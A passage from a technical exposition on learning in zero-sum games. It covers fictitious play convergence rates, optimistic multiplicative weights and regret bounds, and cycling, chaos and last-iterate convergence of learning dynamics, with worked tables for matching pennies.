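After Q stages, about Q³ rounds have passed and the highest total is about Q², so the gap is again of order t^(−1/3). In general, if stage q lasts about q^k rounds and raises the total by about q^(k−1), then after Q stages the total is of order Q^k and about Q^(k+1) rounds have passed.

It is difficult to find a single payoff matrix that produces this behavior in every stage, however long. Because the game is symmetric between the players, the same payoffs determine both how reset actions change the old totals and how old actions change the reset totals. Abernethy and colleagues express the totals and run lengths as polynomials in q, which reduces infinitely many conditions to a finite set of equations for the payoffs.

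So no fixed positive exponent gives a convergence rate for fictitious play that holds in all finite zero-sum games. Abernethy and colleagues leave open how slowly it can converge for a given number of actions. With n actions per player, their exponent is about 1/√n, while the general upper bound allows one as small as 1/(2n − 2). It is also unclear in which games fictitious play converges at Karlin's rate. *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues, 2025) proves that it does in rock-paper-scissors with any number of actions, at least when both players start with the same strategy and break ties in the same way. In these games the actions form a ring in which each beats one neighbour and loses to the other, and the stakes may differ.

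Much of fictitious play's slowness comes from updating in discrete rounds, since the continuous-time version converges at a rate of 1/T. In *Do Not Discretize, Optimize*, Markakis and Santorinaios (2026) obtain the same rate in discrete rounds by changing how far the averages move towards the latest best responses. After t rounds, ordinary fictitious play moves them 1/(t + 1) of the way. Their method instead uses the fraction that minimises the duality gap, subject to a small lower limit that keeps it from getting stuck. The constant in the rate depends on the game. The players would also have to choose the fraction together, so the method is more a way to compute an equilibrium than a way for independent players to learn one.

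### When fictitious play never settles on one equilibrium

In the earlier game with rows (3, 0), (0, 3) and (2, 2), the averages never settled when the column player followed an artificial sequence of runs that doubled in length. Fictitious play produces roughly this sequence on its own.

Let q be the column player's average probability of column 1. Any q between 1/3 and 2/3 is optimal, and while q is strictly inside this range, the row player's best response is row 3. Against row 3, the column player loses 2 in either column, so they have no reason to switch and keep playing the same column until q leaves the range. If q rises above 2/3, the row player switches to row 1, and column 2 soon becomes the smaller loss. The column player then plays column 2 until q falls below 1/3. These swings continue forever at the same width. Crossing the range takes about as many rounds as have already been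 played, so each swing takes about twice as long as the last.

Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, proves that no way of breaking ties can prevent this in a whole class of games. The theorem requires that

- neither player has a strictly dominated action (one can remove such actions first),
- one player's equilibrium strategies fill a region of positive volume in the space of that player's mixed strategies,
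- each of those equilibrium strategies uses every action, and
- that player's average starts outside the region, as it does if there is no earlier history.

That player's average strategy then never converges, although the duality gap still tends to zero. If the payoffs come from a continuous distribution, the equilibrium is unique with probability one, so such games have probability zero. Moon points out that they can arise when payoffs are whole numbers or have some other regular structure.

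### Why √T is the best possible against an adversary

Multiplicative weights doesn't have fictitious play's problem with slow games, because its regret is at most of order √T in every game.

Against an arbitrary opponent, no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than √T. In the earlier example, a fair coin decides which of two actions pays 1, so every learner earns T/2 on average. One side usually comes up more often than the other, so the best action in hindsight earns T/2 + √(T/(2π)) on average. The learner's expected regret is therefore about 0.40√T, and some fixed sequence of payoffs must cause at least that much. For T = 10,000, this lower bound is 40, and the upper bound for multiplicative weights is 59.

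The payoffs in a game between two learners change gradually, unlike the results of coin tosses. In the earlier example with T = 10,000, the players' step size was about 0.008, so one round of learning by the column player changes the payoff of row 1 by less than 0.02, within a possible range of −1 to 2. The latest payoff is therefore a good prediction of the next one. Ordinary multiplicative weights doesn't use this prediction, and Chen and Peng (2020) constructed a 2 by 2 game in which its regret is still of order √T.

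Daskalakis and colleagues showed in 2011 that the average play of two learners can approach equilibrium at a rate of nearly 1/T, where T is the number of rounds. Their algorithm was complicated and required the players to coordinate the timing of their rounds, so they asked whether a simple algorithm could achieve the same rate. In *Optimization, Learning, and Games with Predictable Sequences* (2013), Rakhlin and Sridharan showed that it is enough for each learner to count the latest payoff twice.

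### Optimistic multiplicative weights

The optimistic version of multiplicative weights gives each action the weight

exp(η × (its total payoff + its latest payoff)).

The player acts as if the next round had already happened and had the same payoffs as the last one. The actual payoffs replace this guess in the total when they arrive, so no payoff is permanently counted twice.

Let v(t) be the largest change in any action's payoff between rounds t − 1 and t, and let d(t) be the sum of the absolute changes in the player's own probabilities. For a player with m actions, the regret satisfies

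Regret ≤ (ln m)/η + η Σ v(t)² − (1/(4η)) Σ d(t)².

*Fast Convergence of Regularized Learning in Games* (Syrgkanis, Luo and colleagues, 2015) proves a regret bound with three terms for a family of algorithms. The first term is the same as for ordinary multiplicative weights. The second grows with changes in the payoffs rather than with their size. The third is negative, and it lowers the bound more when the player's own strategy changes more.

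The proof follows the logarithm of the total weight, as before, but takes two steps per round. For a list of total payoffs G, let L(G) = (1/η) ln Σᵢ exp(ηGᵢ), and let p(G) be the probabilities that ordinary multiplicative weights would use. For any two lists a and b, substituting the definitions gives

L(b) − L(a) = p(b)·(b − a) − KL(p(b), p(a))/η,

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Now let G be the totals before round t, g the payoffs in round t, and g′ those in round t − 1. The optimistic player uses x = p(G + g′). Write z = p(G) and z⁺ = p(G + g) for the ordinary strategies before and after the round. Going from G to G + g′ and then from there to G + g gives

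L(G + g) − L(G) = x·g + (z⁺ − x)·(g − g′) − [KL(x, z) + KL(z⁺, x)]/η.

- The term x·g is what the player earns in the round.
- The next term is the cost of a wrong guess. The strategies z⁺ and x come from totals that differ only by g − g′, so their probabilities differ by at most ηv(t) in total, and the cost is at most ηv(t)².
- By Pinsker's inequality, each divergence is at least half the square of the total difference in probabilities. The player's move from one round's strategy to the next passes through z, and the two legs of this trip together contribute at least d(t)²/(4η).

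Finally, L starts at (ln m)/η and ends no lower than the best action's total payoff. Adding up all the rounds gives the bound.

### Adding the two players' bounds

Suppose the payoffs lie between −1 and 1, the row player has m actions, the column player has n, and both use the optimistic rule with the same η. A row's payoff can change only because the column player's probabilities change, and it can't change by more than the sum of those changes. So the row player's v(t) is at most the column player's d(t), and the reverse also holds. In round 1 there is no earlier payoff, the guess is zero, and v(1) is at most 1. Adding the bounds therefore gives

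R₁ + R₂ ≤ ln(mn)/η + 2η + (η − 1/(4η)) Σ [d₁(t)² + d₂(t)²],

where d₁ and d₂ are the movements of the row and column players and the sum starts at round 2.

The row player pays η d₂(t)² because the column player moved, but the column player's own bound contains −d₂(t)²/(4η) for the same movement. At η = 1/2 the two cancel exactly, which leaves

**R₁ + R₂ ≤ 2 ln(mn) + 1.**

This doesn't depend on T. The duality gap of the averages is therefore at most (2 ln(mn) + 1)/T.

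In the example game with rows (2, −1) and (−1, 1), the payoffs span 3 instead of 2, so the bound on total regret becomes 1.5 × (2 ln 4 + 1) ≈ 5.7. After 10,000 rounds, the optimistic rule guarantees a gap of at most 0.0006, compared with 0.035 for ordinary multiplicative weights. The optimistic rule guarantees 0.035 after about 160 rounds.

With η slightly below 1/2, the bracket in front of the sum is negative. The total regret can't be negative in a zero-sum game because the duality gap can't be, so the sum of the players' squared movements stays bounded however long they play. This also bounds each player's own regret by a constant. Tsuchiya (2025), in *Tight Regret Upper and Lower Bounds for Optimistic Hedge*, shows that with η = 1/(2√3), neither player's regret exceeds 3√3 ln(mn) + 1/√3. *Stability and Convergence of Optimistic Exponential Weights with Asymmetric Step Sizes* (2026) proves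 that the current strategies also converge for small enough step sizes.

The cancellation requires both players to use such a rule. Against an adversary who changes the payoffs sharply in every round, Σ v(t)² grows in proportion to T, and a player with η = 1/2 has no useful guarantee. Rakhlin and Sridharan fix this by shrinking the step size as the observed changes add up and mixing in a very small amount of uniform play. The regret is then of order √T against any opponent, up to a logarithmic factor, and if both players use this method, the averages are still within order (ln m + ln T)/T of equilibrium. Syrgkanis and colleagues give a similar safeguard for their whole family of algorithms. They also show that in any finite game with a fixed number of players, each player's regret can be kept to order T^(1/4), so the record of play approaches coarse correlated equilibrium faster than with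 ordinary multiplicative weights.

### Can anything be faster than 1/T?

If the players have to learn the payoffs, no algorithm can guarantee that the plain average of their play approaches equilibrium at a rate faster than 1/T, where T is the number of rounds. Suppose one of two rows always pays 1 and the other always pays 0, but the row player doesn't know which is which. In at least one of the two possible games, the player puts at least half of the probability on the wrong row in round 1. That round makes up 1/T of the average, so the duality gap in that game is at least 1/(2T), however well the player does afterwards.

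Tsuchiya proves that the constant 2 ln(mn), where m and n are the players' numbers of actions, is exactly right for the optimistic rule with η = 1/2, apart from the added 1. The proof uses a game in which each player has one action that is better than all the others by the same small amount Δ, whatever the opponent does. A player with m actions starts with probability 1/m on that action and needs about (ln m)/(ηΔ) rounds to find it. Each of those rounds adds about Δ to the regret, so the total is about (ln m)/η, regardless of Δ.

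A player who knows how many actions the opponent has can do better by adjusting the step size. Tsuchiya's bound on total regret for two such players is

2√(ln m (ln n + 1/2)) + 2√(ln n (ln m + 1/2)).

If one player has two actions and the other has a million, this is about 14, compared with 30 for the standard choice. The improvement disappears when both players have the same number of actions.

These lower bounds apply only to the optimistic rule. Follow the leader, for example, has bounded regret in the game with one slightly better action, because it switches to that action almost at once. It is an open question whether some other rule that uses only its own past payoffs could avoid the logarithm in every game.

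### Constant step sizes

With a fixed η, ordinary multiplicative weights has regret at most (ln n)/η + ηT/8, so its regret per round can level off at η/8. This happens under the alternating payoffs that make follow the leader fail. The player keeps about 1/2 + η/8 of the probability on the action whose next payoff is zero, and so falls behind the best action by about η/8 per round indefinitely. For two players, the general bound guarantees only that the gap of the average strategies eventually falls to about η/4.

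In some games, the regret per round vanishes even with a fixed step size. *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2019) studies a version of gradient descent in 2 by 2 games with a unique equilibrium in which both players mix. If one action's total payoff exceeds the other's by ℓ, the player uses it with probability 1/2 + ηℓ/2, capped at 1, where η is the step size. For every fixed η, each player's regret after T rounds is of order √T, so the players' average strategies converge to the exact equilibrium.

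The current strategies, by contrast, move away from equilibrium, and after finitely many rounds at least one player is always playing a pure strategy. The proof relies on this instability. In a plot of their total payoffs, the players circle the equilibrium, and each circuit takes them further out by a roughly constant amount. A wider circuit takes proportionally longer, because the players spend most of it at the edges, where their strategies don't change. Hence k circuits take about k² rounds, as in the table for rock-paper-scissors. Regret builds up only when strategies change, which happens a bounded number of times per circuit, so it is of order k, or √T. Bailey and Piliouras also give a game in which regret does grow at this rate.

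For the larger rock-paper-scissors games, Lazarsfeld and colleagues prove the same √T rate for gradient descent from almost all starting points, if both players start with the same strategy. Their proof requires a large fixed step size. The larger the step size, the more gradient descent resembles fictitious play, and when the step size is large enough, it cycles through the actions just as regularly.

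The optimistic rule keeps total regret constant with any fixed η up to 1/2, and the upper limit may be unnecessary. As η grows without bound, the rule becomes optimistic fictitious play, in which each player best-responds to the opponent's history with the latest action counted twice. In *Optimism Without Regularization*, Lazarsfeld and colleagues prove that its total regret stays bounded in 2 by 2 games with a unique fully mixed equilibrium, however the players break ties. Without optimism, fictitious play still has regret of order √T in matching pennies, even when the players update in turn. Constant regret has not been proved for optimistic fictitious play in larger games, but in experiments on two 15 by 15 games its regret stayed roughly constant for 10,000 rounds, while that of ordinary fictitious play grew like √T.

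## Do the players' current strategies settle down too?

With multiplicative weights and closely related algorithms, the players' current strategies generally don't settle down. If the only equilibrium is mixed, they circle around it, and in discrete rounds they usually spiral away from it. Their average strategies still converge, and even a game as small as matching pennies shows how both can happen at once.

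### Matching pennies in log-odds

The row player wins 1 if the two choices match and loses 1 if they differ, so the only equilibrium is for both players to toss a fair coin. Let p and q be the row and column players' probabilities of heads. Multiplicative weights is easiest to follow in log-odds,

a = ln(p/(1 − p)) and b = ln(q/(1 − q)),

which are both zero at equilibrium. In these terms 2p − 1 = tanh(a/2), where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1.

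Heads earns the row player 2q − 1 and tails earns 1 − 2q. Each round therefore adds η times the difference to a, where η is the step size. The column player wants the opposite, so in each round

- a rises by 2η tanh(b/2),
- b falls by 2η tanh(a/2).

Now let the rounds become very short, shrink the step in proportion, and measure time in units of η. The rule becomes a pair of differential equations, a′ = 2 tanh(b/2) and b′ = −2 tanh(a/2). Consider the quantity

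E = ln cosh(a/2) + ln cosh(b/2).

The rate of change of E is ½ tanh(a/2) a′ + ½ tanh(b/2) b′, and substituting the two equations gives zero, so E stays constant. Since E is zero at equilibrium and positive everywhere else, play stays on a closed curve around the equilibrium. In terms of probabilities, p(1 − p)q(1 − q) stays constant. If the players start at p = 0.731 and q = 0.5, each player's probability of heads swings between 0.269 and 0.731 forever.

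Bailey and Piliouras (2019), in *Multi-Agent Learning in Network Zero-Sum Games is a Hamiltonian System*, call such a quantity the energy of the game. They compare continuous-time gradient descent in matching pennies to a mass on a spring, with one player's strategy as the position and the other's as the momentum. They also explain why energy grows in discrete rounds. The curves of constant energy enclose convex regions, and in each round play moves in a straight line along the tangent to the curve it is on. A tangent to a convex region never enters it, so energy can't fall.

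The table shows the discrete rule with η = 1/2, starting from a = 1 and b = 0. With this step size, a rises by 2q − 1 each round and b falls by 2p − 1.

| Round | Current p | Current q | Energy | Average p so far | Average q so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.500 | 0.12 | 0.731 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 0.443 | 0.188 | 0.25 | 0.635 | 0.315 |
| 9 | 0.115 | 0.600 | 0.47 | 0.435 | 0.342 |
| 13 | 0.567 | 0.940 | 0.76 | 0.399 | 0.506 |
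| 17 | 0.967 | 0.612 | 1.06 | 0.514 | 0.577 |
| 23 | 0.511 | 0.012 | 1.55 | 0.597 | 0.458 |
| 30 | 0.004 | 0.628 | 2.09 | 0.475 | 0.396 |
| 37 | 0.540 | 0.998 | 2.53 | 0.414 | 0.502 |
| 45 | 0.999 | 0.545 | 2.99 | 0.509 | 0.572 |

The first circuit takes about 17 rounds and the second about 28. By round 45 the row player is almost certain to play heads, and the duality gap of the current strategies is 1.09, out of a maximum of 2. The duality gap of the average strategies is 0.16.

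### Why the averages converge anyway

Adding up the row player's updates over T rounds gives a simple formula for the column player's average:

average q − 1/2 = (final a − initial a) / (4ηT).

The current strategy depends on the log-odds, while the opponent's average depends on the log-odds divided by the number of rounds, T. The averages can therefore converge even if the log-odds swing more and more widely, as long as the swings grow more slowly than T. In continuous time, a returns to its starting value after each circuit, so the column player's average over a complete circuit is exactly 1/2.

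In discrete rounds with a fixed step, the swings grow much as they do for gradient descent in the previous section. Once the swings are large, a circuit whose largest log-odds is L takes about 2L/η rounds and raises L by about 8η. After t rounds, L therefore reaches about 2.8η√t, and the averages are within about 0.7/√t of 1/2. With η = 0.1 and 10,000 rounds, the averages are within 0.007 of equilibrium, but the log-odds swing out to about 28, where the less likely action has a probability below one in a trillion.

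### Recurrence in continuous time

Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that the same circling occurs in every two-player zero-sum game with a fully mixed equilibrium, meaning one in which both players use every action. Their result covers a family of continuous-time rules called follow the regularised leader. Under these rules, each player chooses the strategy that maximises total past payoff minus a penalty for being too concentrated on a few actions. One penalty gives multiplicative weights, another gives a form of gradient descent, and the two players may use different penalties.

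The proof uses two facts. First, the dynamics preserve volume in the space of payoff totals. An action's payoff depends only on the opponent's strategy, so a player's totals never affect their own rate of change, and a cloud of starting points can change shape but not volume. Second, a quantity like E stays constant, which keeps the differences between the totals bounded. A cloud that keeps its volume while moving forever within a bounded region must eventually overlap its earlier positions, because the region doesn't have room for infinitely many separate copies. Poincaré's recurrence theorem uses this reasoning to show that almost every trajectory returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often.

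Recurrence means that a trajectory comes back close to where it started, not necessarily that it repeats exactly. In matching pennies, each trajectory is a closed loop, so it does repeat. *From Darwin to Poincaré and von Neumann* (Boone and Piliouras, 2019) proves the same for a single population playing rock-paper-scissors against itself, where only two quantities vary. With more actions, a recurrent trajectory may never repeat exactly.

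Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that the players' current strategies can keep cycling even when the players learn quickly. In continuous time, each player's total regret stays below a constant whatever the opponents do, so their average strategies converge at a rate of 1/T.

The result changes if no equilibrium is fully mixed, because the probability of playing any action that no equilibrium uses falls to zero. Play continues among the remaining actions. If we add a fourth action to rock-paper-scissors that loses to the other three, both players abandon it, and their strategies then circle as before. If the game's only equilibrium is pure, each player is left with one action, so the current strategies converge.

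### Drift to the boundary in discrete rounds

Two 2018 papers showed that the outward spiral is typical of discrete multiplicative weights. In *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*, Cheung assumes a fully mixed equilibrium, payoffs between −1 and 1, and a constant step size of at most 1/4. Under these assumptions, unless the players start at an equilibrium, the smallest of their action probabilities tends to zero.

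Cheung's proof uses a version of the energy that allows for different step sizes between players. Each round raises the energy by an amount that depends on how unequal the payoffs of a player's actions are. If the energy stayed below some limit, play would remain in a region that excludes both the equilibria and the boundary, where some probability is zero. In that region the energy rises by at least a fixed positive amount each round, so it would eventually pass the limit, which is a contradiction.

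The action with the tiny probability can change over time. Cheung also proves that if the fully mixed equilibrium is unique and the step is small enough, at least two probabilities repeatedly fall arbitrarily close to zero and then rise back above some fixed level. The table shows this for matching pennies, where the row player's probability of heads falls to 0.004 and then rises to 0.999.

Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, independently proved the drift to the boundary. Their theorem covers the wider family of regularised rules and allows some decreasing step sizes. For rules that can reach the boundary exactly, such as gradient descent, it guarantees only that play comes arbitrarily close to the boundary infinitely often. (Their later result for gradient descent in 2 by 2 games, described in the previous section, is stronger.)

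### What smaller steps change

Near the equilibrium of matching pennies, each round with step size η multiplies the players' distance from equilibrium, measured in log-odds, by √(1 + η²). With η = 0.1, a circuit around the equilibrium takes about 63 rounds and increases the distance by 37%. If the players instead choose the step size with the best regret bound for T rounds, which here is √(2 ln 2 / T), the distance doubles over those T rounds. A larger T makes the outward spiral slower, but the distance still doubles by the last round.

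If the step size shrinks during play, the result depends on how the update rule uses it. If both players multiply their existing weights by exp(ηₜ × latest payoff), with the same step size ηₜ in round t, the tangent argument applies to every round. The energy therefore never falls, and the current strategies can't converge to the mixed equilibrium, however quickly the steps shrink.

The rule from the proof of the regret bound instead recomputes each weight as exp(ηₜ × total payoff). As ηₜ shrinks, this also scales down the effect of old payoffs, which pulls both players towards equal probabilities. In matching pennies with ηₜ = c/√t, the log-odds near equilibrium are proportional to t^((c² − 1)/2). Play therefore spirals slowly outwards at c ≈ 1.18, the value usually used for the regret bound, but inwards when c is below 1. So in this game the current strategies can converge while regret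 stays low, provided that the players observe exact expected payoffs.

### Chaos

Discrete rounds also make play sensitive to its starting point. In matching pennies, each round multiplies the area of a tiny patch of starting points, drawn in the plane of a and b, by

1 + 16η² p(1 − p)q(1 − q).

Near equilibrium, the area is multiplied by 1 + η² each round. With η = 0.1, it grows by 1% per round and doubles in about 70 rounds. In continuous time, it wouldn't grow.

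Cheung and Piliouras (2019), in *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization*, prove exponential growth of this kind for every two-player zero-sum game except those whose payoff is a sum of two terms, each depending on only one player's choice. The result requires a small enough step size η and holds only while every probability stays above a fixed positive level. They conclude that multiplicative weights is Lyapunov chaotic, meaning that small differences in starting points grow exponentially. A small difference doubles in at most on the order of 1/η² rounds.

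Play in matching pennies is less wild than the word "chaos" may suggest. Near the equilibrium, the patch rotates and expands at a steady rate, so play there is easy to predict from a good measurement of its position. The patch also almost stops growing when either player is close to a pure strategy. But the theorem implies that, while play remains away from the boundary, no forecast stays accurate for long unless the observer knows the starting point extremely precisely.

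Growth in volume gives another proof that play reaches extremes. Payoff totals change by a limited amount per round, so the volume can't grow exponentially forever, and some trajectories from every patch must approach the boundary. Cheung and Piliouras extend this argument to steps of order 1/√t with a large enough constant. In *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020), they prove that under a mild condition on the game and with small enough steps, there are starting points arbitrarily close to any given strategies from which both players eventually put almost all their probability on one action each. This can happen even if the only equilibrium is fully mixed. In the matching pennies example, both players put 98% on heads in round 41.

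### When players see only each other's actions

So far the players have observed exact expected payoffs, but random noise in these observations makes the drift worse. *Multi-agent learning under uncertainty* (2025) finds that noise pushes regularised learning away from a fully mixed equilibrium in zero-sum games, and that the average time to return is infinite. *The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games* (2025) proves that in noisy continuous-time learning, every player comes close to a pure strategy in finite time and play can converge only to pure equilibria. The paper leaves open what happens when the learning rate shrinks to zero.

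In an ordinary repeated game, players see which actions their opponents took but not the probabilities behind them. Muthukumar, Phade and Sahai (2020), in *On the Impossibility of Convergence of Mixed Strategies with Optimal No-Regret Learning*, study this case for 2 by 2 games whose only equilibrium is fully mixed. They assume that each player's rule

- has regret of order √T, the best possible rate against an adversary,
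- depends only on the round number and on how often the opponent has used each action, and
- is monotonic, so that in any given round, a higher frequency of one opposing action always moves the player's probabilities in the same direction, or not at all.

Under these assumptions, the probability that both players' current strategies converge to the equilibrium is less than 1.

The row player's strategy can keep swinging at random even when the column player has reached equilibrium and tosses a fair coin in every round. After t tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about √t. The row player's log-odds are twice this difference multiplied by ηₜ = 1.18/√t, so their standard deviation stays at about 2.4 however large t becomes. In any late round, there is about a 64% chance that the row player plays one action with probability above 3/4. These swings wouldn't occur if the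 row player could see the column player's mixed strategy, because both actions have the same expected payoff against it.

A rule that ignored such small imbalances would have too much regret. Suppose the opponent tosses coins for a long time and then plays only heads for the last k√t rounds, for some large constant k. A player who stays near 1/2 earns almost nothing in those rounds, while always playing heads would have earned k√t. To keep regret of order √t, the player must react to an imbalance of order √t. But coin tosses regularly produce imbalances of that size by chance, and a player who looks only at frequencies can't distinguish them from a real change in the opponent's behaviour.

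Muthukumar and colleagues argue that when both players learn, their strategies cannot both converge to equilibrium. If the column player's strategy did converge, the resulting actions would be random enough to keep the row player's strategy fluctuating.

The theorem also covers some rules that give recent actions a bounded amount of extra weight, including optimistic ones, and some rules with adaptive step sizes. With exact feedback, by contrast, *Last-Iterate Convergence* (Daskalakis and Panageas, 2018) shows that optimistic multiplicative weights can make the current strategies converge. Muthukumar and colleagues conjecture that monotonicity is unnecessary, but the dependence on frequencies does limit the theorem. The argument also doesn't rule out convergence for players who accept slower learning. If regret may grow like T^0.6, for example, a player can ignore imbalances of order √t and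 react only to larger ones, which coin tosses rarely produce.

### When the current strategy matters

The difference between average and current strategies matters if someone stops training and uses only the latest strategy. After round 45 in the table, the row player's current strategy has an exploitability of 0.999, so an opponent who always plays tails wins almost every round, while the average strategy has an exploitability of only 0.018. Running the algorithm longer would improve the average strategy but make the current one worse on most later rounds.

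It also matters if an opponent can track the current strategy. Suppose the column player switches to always playing tails in round 46. The row player's log-odds start at 7.4 and fall by 1 per round, so the column player wins about 6.6 in total over the next eight rounds, after which the row player starts to favour tails. The regret bound limits such losses over the long run, even against an opponent who sees the mixed strategy in every round, but only if the player keeps learning.

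In some settings the swings themselves do harm. Cheung and Piliouras give the example of two competing political parties whose positions are moderate on average but alternate between extremes, so the average would poorly describe how people were governed.

The swings don't matter, however, if the goal is to compute an equilibrium, because one can use the players' average strategies instead. They also don't matter to a low-regret player who cares only about total payoff over many rounds.

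## Which algorithms make the current strategy converge?

Multiplicative weights makes the players' current strategies spiral away from a mixed equilibrium, but fairly small changes to the rule can make them spiral inwards. Players can look one step ahead, add a penalty for moving far from a reference strategy, or play their own running averages. These methods differ in how fast they converge, what the players have to observe, and which rounds their guarantees cover.

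### Three kinds of convergence during play

Cai, Farina and colleagues (2025), in *On Separation Between Best-Iterate, Random-Iterate, and Last-Iterate Convergence*, distinguish three guarantees about the strategies that players actually use:

- Last-iterate convergence means that the duality gap of the current strategies tends to zero, so every late enough round is close to equilibrium.
- Random-iterate convergence means that the average of the gaps over the first T rounds tends to zero, so a round picked at random probably has a small gap.
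- Best-iterate convergence means that the smallest gap so far tends to zero.

Last-iterate convergence implies random-iterate convergence, which implies best-iterate convergence. The reverse implications fail. Players who are at equilibrium except in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on have random-iterate but not last-iterate convergence, and players who are at equilibrium only in those rounds have only best-iterate convergence.

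Random-iterate convergence also implies that the average strategies converge, because the gap of the averages is at most the average of the gaps. The converse fails in matching pennies, where multiplicative weights in continuous time circles the equilibrium on a fixed curve, so the averages converge but the gap stays above some positive level.

The interesting guarantees hold in every round. A guarantee for a single round T chosen in advance means little, because players could run any no-regret algorithm for T − 1 rounds and then play their average strategies in round T, as *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* points out.

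### Looking ahead

Suppose the row player picks any real number x, the column player picks any real number y, and the column player pays xy. The only equilibrium is (0, 0). If both players take gradient steps of size η, x rises by ηy and y falls by ηx. The squared distance from equilibrium becomes

(x + ηy)² + (y − ηx)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²),

so play spirals outwards whatever the step size.

The extragradient method, which G. M. Korpelevich published in 1976, adds a tentative step. The players first move to x′ = x + ηy and y′ = y − ηx and observe the payoffs there. Then they return to (x, y) and take the real step using those payoffs:

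- x⁺ = x + ηy′ = (1 − η²)x + ηy,
- y⁺ = y − ηx′ = (1 − η²)y − ηx.

This step differs from the plain step only in that it also shrinks each player's own number by a fraction η², which pulls play towards equilibrium. Each step now multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by 1 − η² + η⁴, which is below 1 for any η between 0 and 1.

Each extragradient update uses payoffs at two points. The optimistic gradient method, due to L. D. Popov (1980), needs them at only one, because it predicts the opponent's next move from the last two. The row player adds η(2y − y_prev), where y_prev is the column player's previous number, and the column player does the same with the sign reversed. Optimistic multiplicative weights makes the same prediction by counting the latest payoff twice. The table shows the distance from equilibrium for η = 0.4, starting from (1, 0).

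| Updates | Plain gradient | Extragradient | Optimistic gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.45 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 2.10 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| 20 | 4.41 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| 40 | 19.5 | 0.056 | 0.015 |

In a matrix game, the players must also move back to the nearest valid probabilities after each step. Two papers proved in 2022 that, with this step included, the gap of the current strategies shrinks at a rate of 1/√T for both methods. Earlier lower bounds show that neither method can shrink it faster in general.

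The distances in the table shrink geometrically, as they do in any fixed game, but for every T there is a game in which the gap is still of order 1/√T after T updates. These games have very low stakes. If the column player pays σxy instead of xy, extragradient reduces the distance to about exp(−η²σ²T/2) after T updates, which is still 0.61 when σ = 1/(η√T). The players can then gain an amount of order σ, or 1/(η√T), by moving a distance of 1. The 1/√T rate is what Cai and colleagues call uniform, meaning that it depends only on the number of actions and the range of payoffs.

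Some accelerated versions also pull the players back towards their starting point, less strongly over time. They converge at a uniform rate of 1/T, the best possible for methods that use only gradients.

An algorithm can converge without having low regret. *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* studies a version of multiplicative weights whose tentative step is much larger than its real one. In games with a unique equilibrium, the gap shrinks geometrically, at a rate that depends on the game, if the players reduce the tentative step once they are close to the equilibrium.

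The same paper proves that this is not a no-regret algorithm. In matching pennies, suppose the row player starts almost entirely on heads and the column player almost entirely on tails. With a huge tentative step, both tentative strategies are pure tails. If the tentative rounds count as play, the row player at first wins those rounds but loses nearly all the others. Always playing tails would have won nearly every round in this early period, which lasts longer the closer the players start to pure strategies.

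### Adding a penalty

Choose a reference strategy for each player, x⁰ and y⁰, and change the payoff to

xᵀAy − τ KL(x, x⁰) + τ KL(y, y⁰),

where KL is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence and τ > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. Each player now pays for moving away from their reference. Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025), in *The Harder Path*, note that this modified game has exactly one equilibrium, even if the original has many.

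The penalty makes the influence of old payoffs in multiplicative weights fade exponentially, because every round moves the logarithm of each action's weight a fraction ητ of the way back to its reference value. In matching pennies with uniform references, a round near equilibrium multiplies the distance from equilibrium, measured in log-odds, by √((1 − ητ)² + η²), compared with √(1 + η²) without the penalty. For η = 0.1 and τ = 0.2, the distance halves about every 46 rounds instead of growing by 0.5% per round.

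In matching pennies the reference happens to be the equilibrium. Usually it isn't, and the players converge to a slightly wrong point. Let (x*, y*) be the equilibrium of the modified game with uniform references, where the row player has m actions and the column player n. No other strategy x does better for the row player in the modified game, so

xᵀAy* − (x*)ᵀAy* ≤ τ [KL(x, x⁰) − KL(x*, x⁰)] ≤ τ ln m.

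With the same bound for the column player, the duality gap in the original game is at most τ ln(mn).

A smaller penalty therefore reduces the error but slows convergence. Players who know T in advance can set τ in proportion to (log T)/T and reach a gap of the same order, though only at the end. If they don't know T, they can shrink τ as they go, but the proven rate for this is only about T^(−1/4) under full feedback, according to *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*.

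The other remedy is to keep the penalty and move the reference. In the game with payoff xy, suppose the reference is a distance r from equilibrium and the penalty is τ/2 times the squared distance from the reference. The modified game's equilibrium is then τr/√(1 + τ²) from the original equilibrium, or 0.196r for τ = 0.2. If the players make that point their new reference and start again, the distance falls by the same factor. Three such moves bring it below 1% of its original value without weakening the penalty. Neural-network systems for the board game Stratego use this kind of regularisation.

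### Playing the average

If the averages converge anyway, players could simply play them. The difficulty is that each player then sees payoffs against the opponent's average, while the learning algorithm needs payoffs against the opponent's latest strategy. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* solves this by subtraction. Each player runs a learning algorithm privately and does the following in round t:

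1. The algorithm produces a strategy xᵗ, which the player does not play.
2. The player plays the average x̄ᵗ of x¹, …, xᵗ and observes the payoffs Aȳᵗ against the opponent's average.
3. The player multiplies these payoffs by t and subtracts the payoffs recovered in all earlier rounds.
4. The player gives the result to the algorithm as the payoffs of round t.

Because payoffs are linear, t·Aȳᵗ is the sum Ay¹ + … + Ayᵗ. If the earlier recovered payoffs were correct, subtracting them leaves Ayᵗ. In round 1 the average is the strategy itself, so the first recovered payoffs are correct, and by induction so are the rest. The two private algorithms therefore behave exactly as if they were playing each other directly.

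In the earlier four-round example, with rows (2, −1) and (−1, 1), the column player's first two private strategies put probabilities 0.5 and 0.414 on column 1. In round 2 the column player plays their average, 0.457, against which row 1 earns 0.3715. The row player doubles this payoff and subtracts the 0.5 that row 1 earned in round 1. The result, 0.243, is what row 1 would have earned against the second private strategy.

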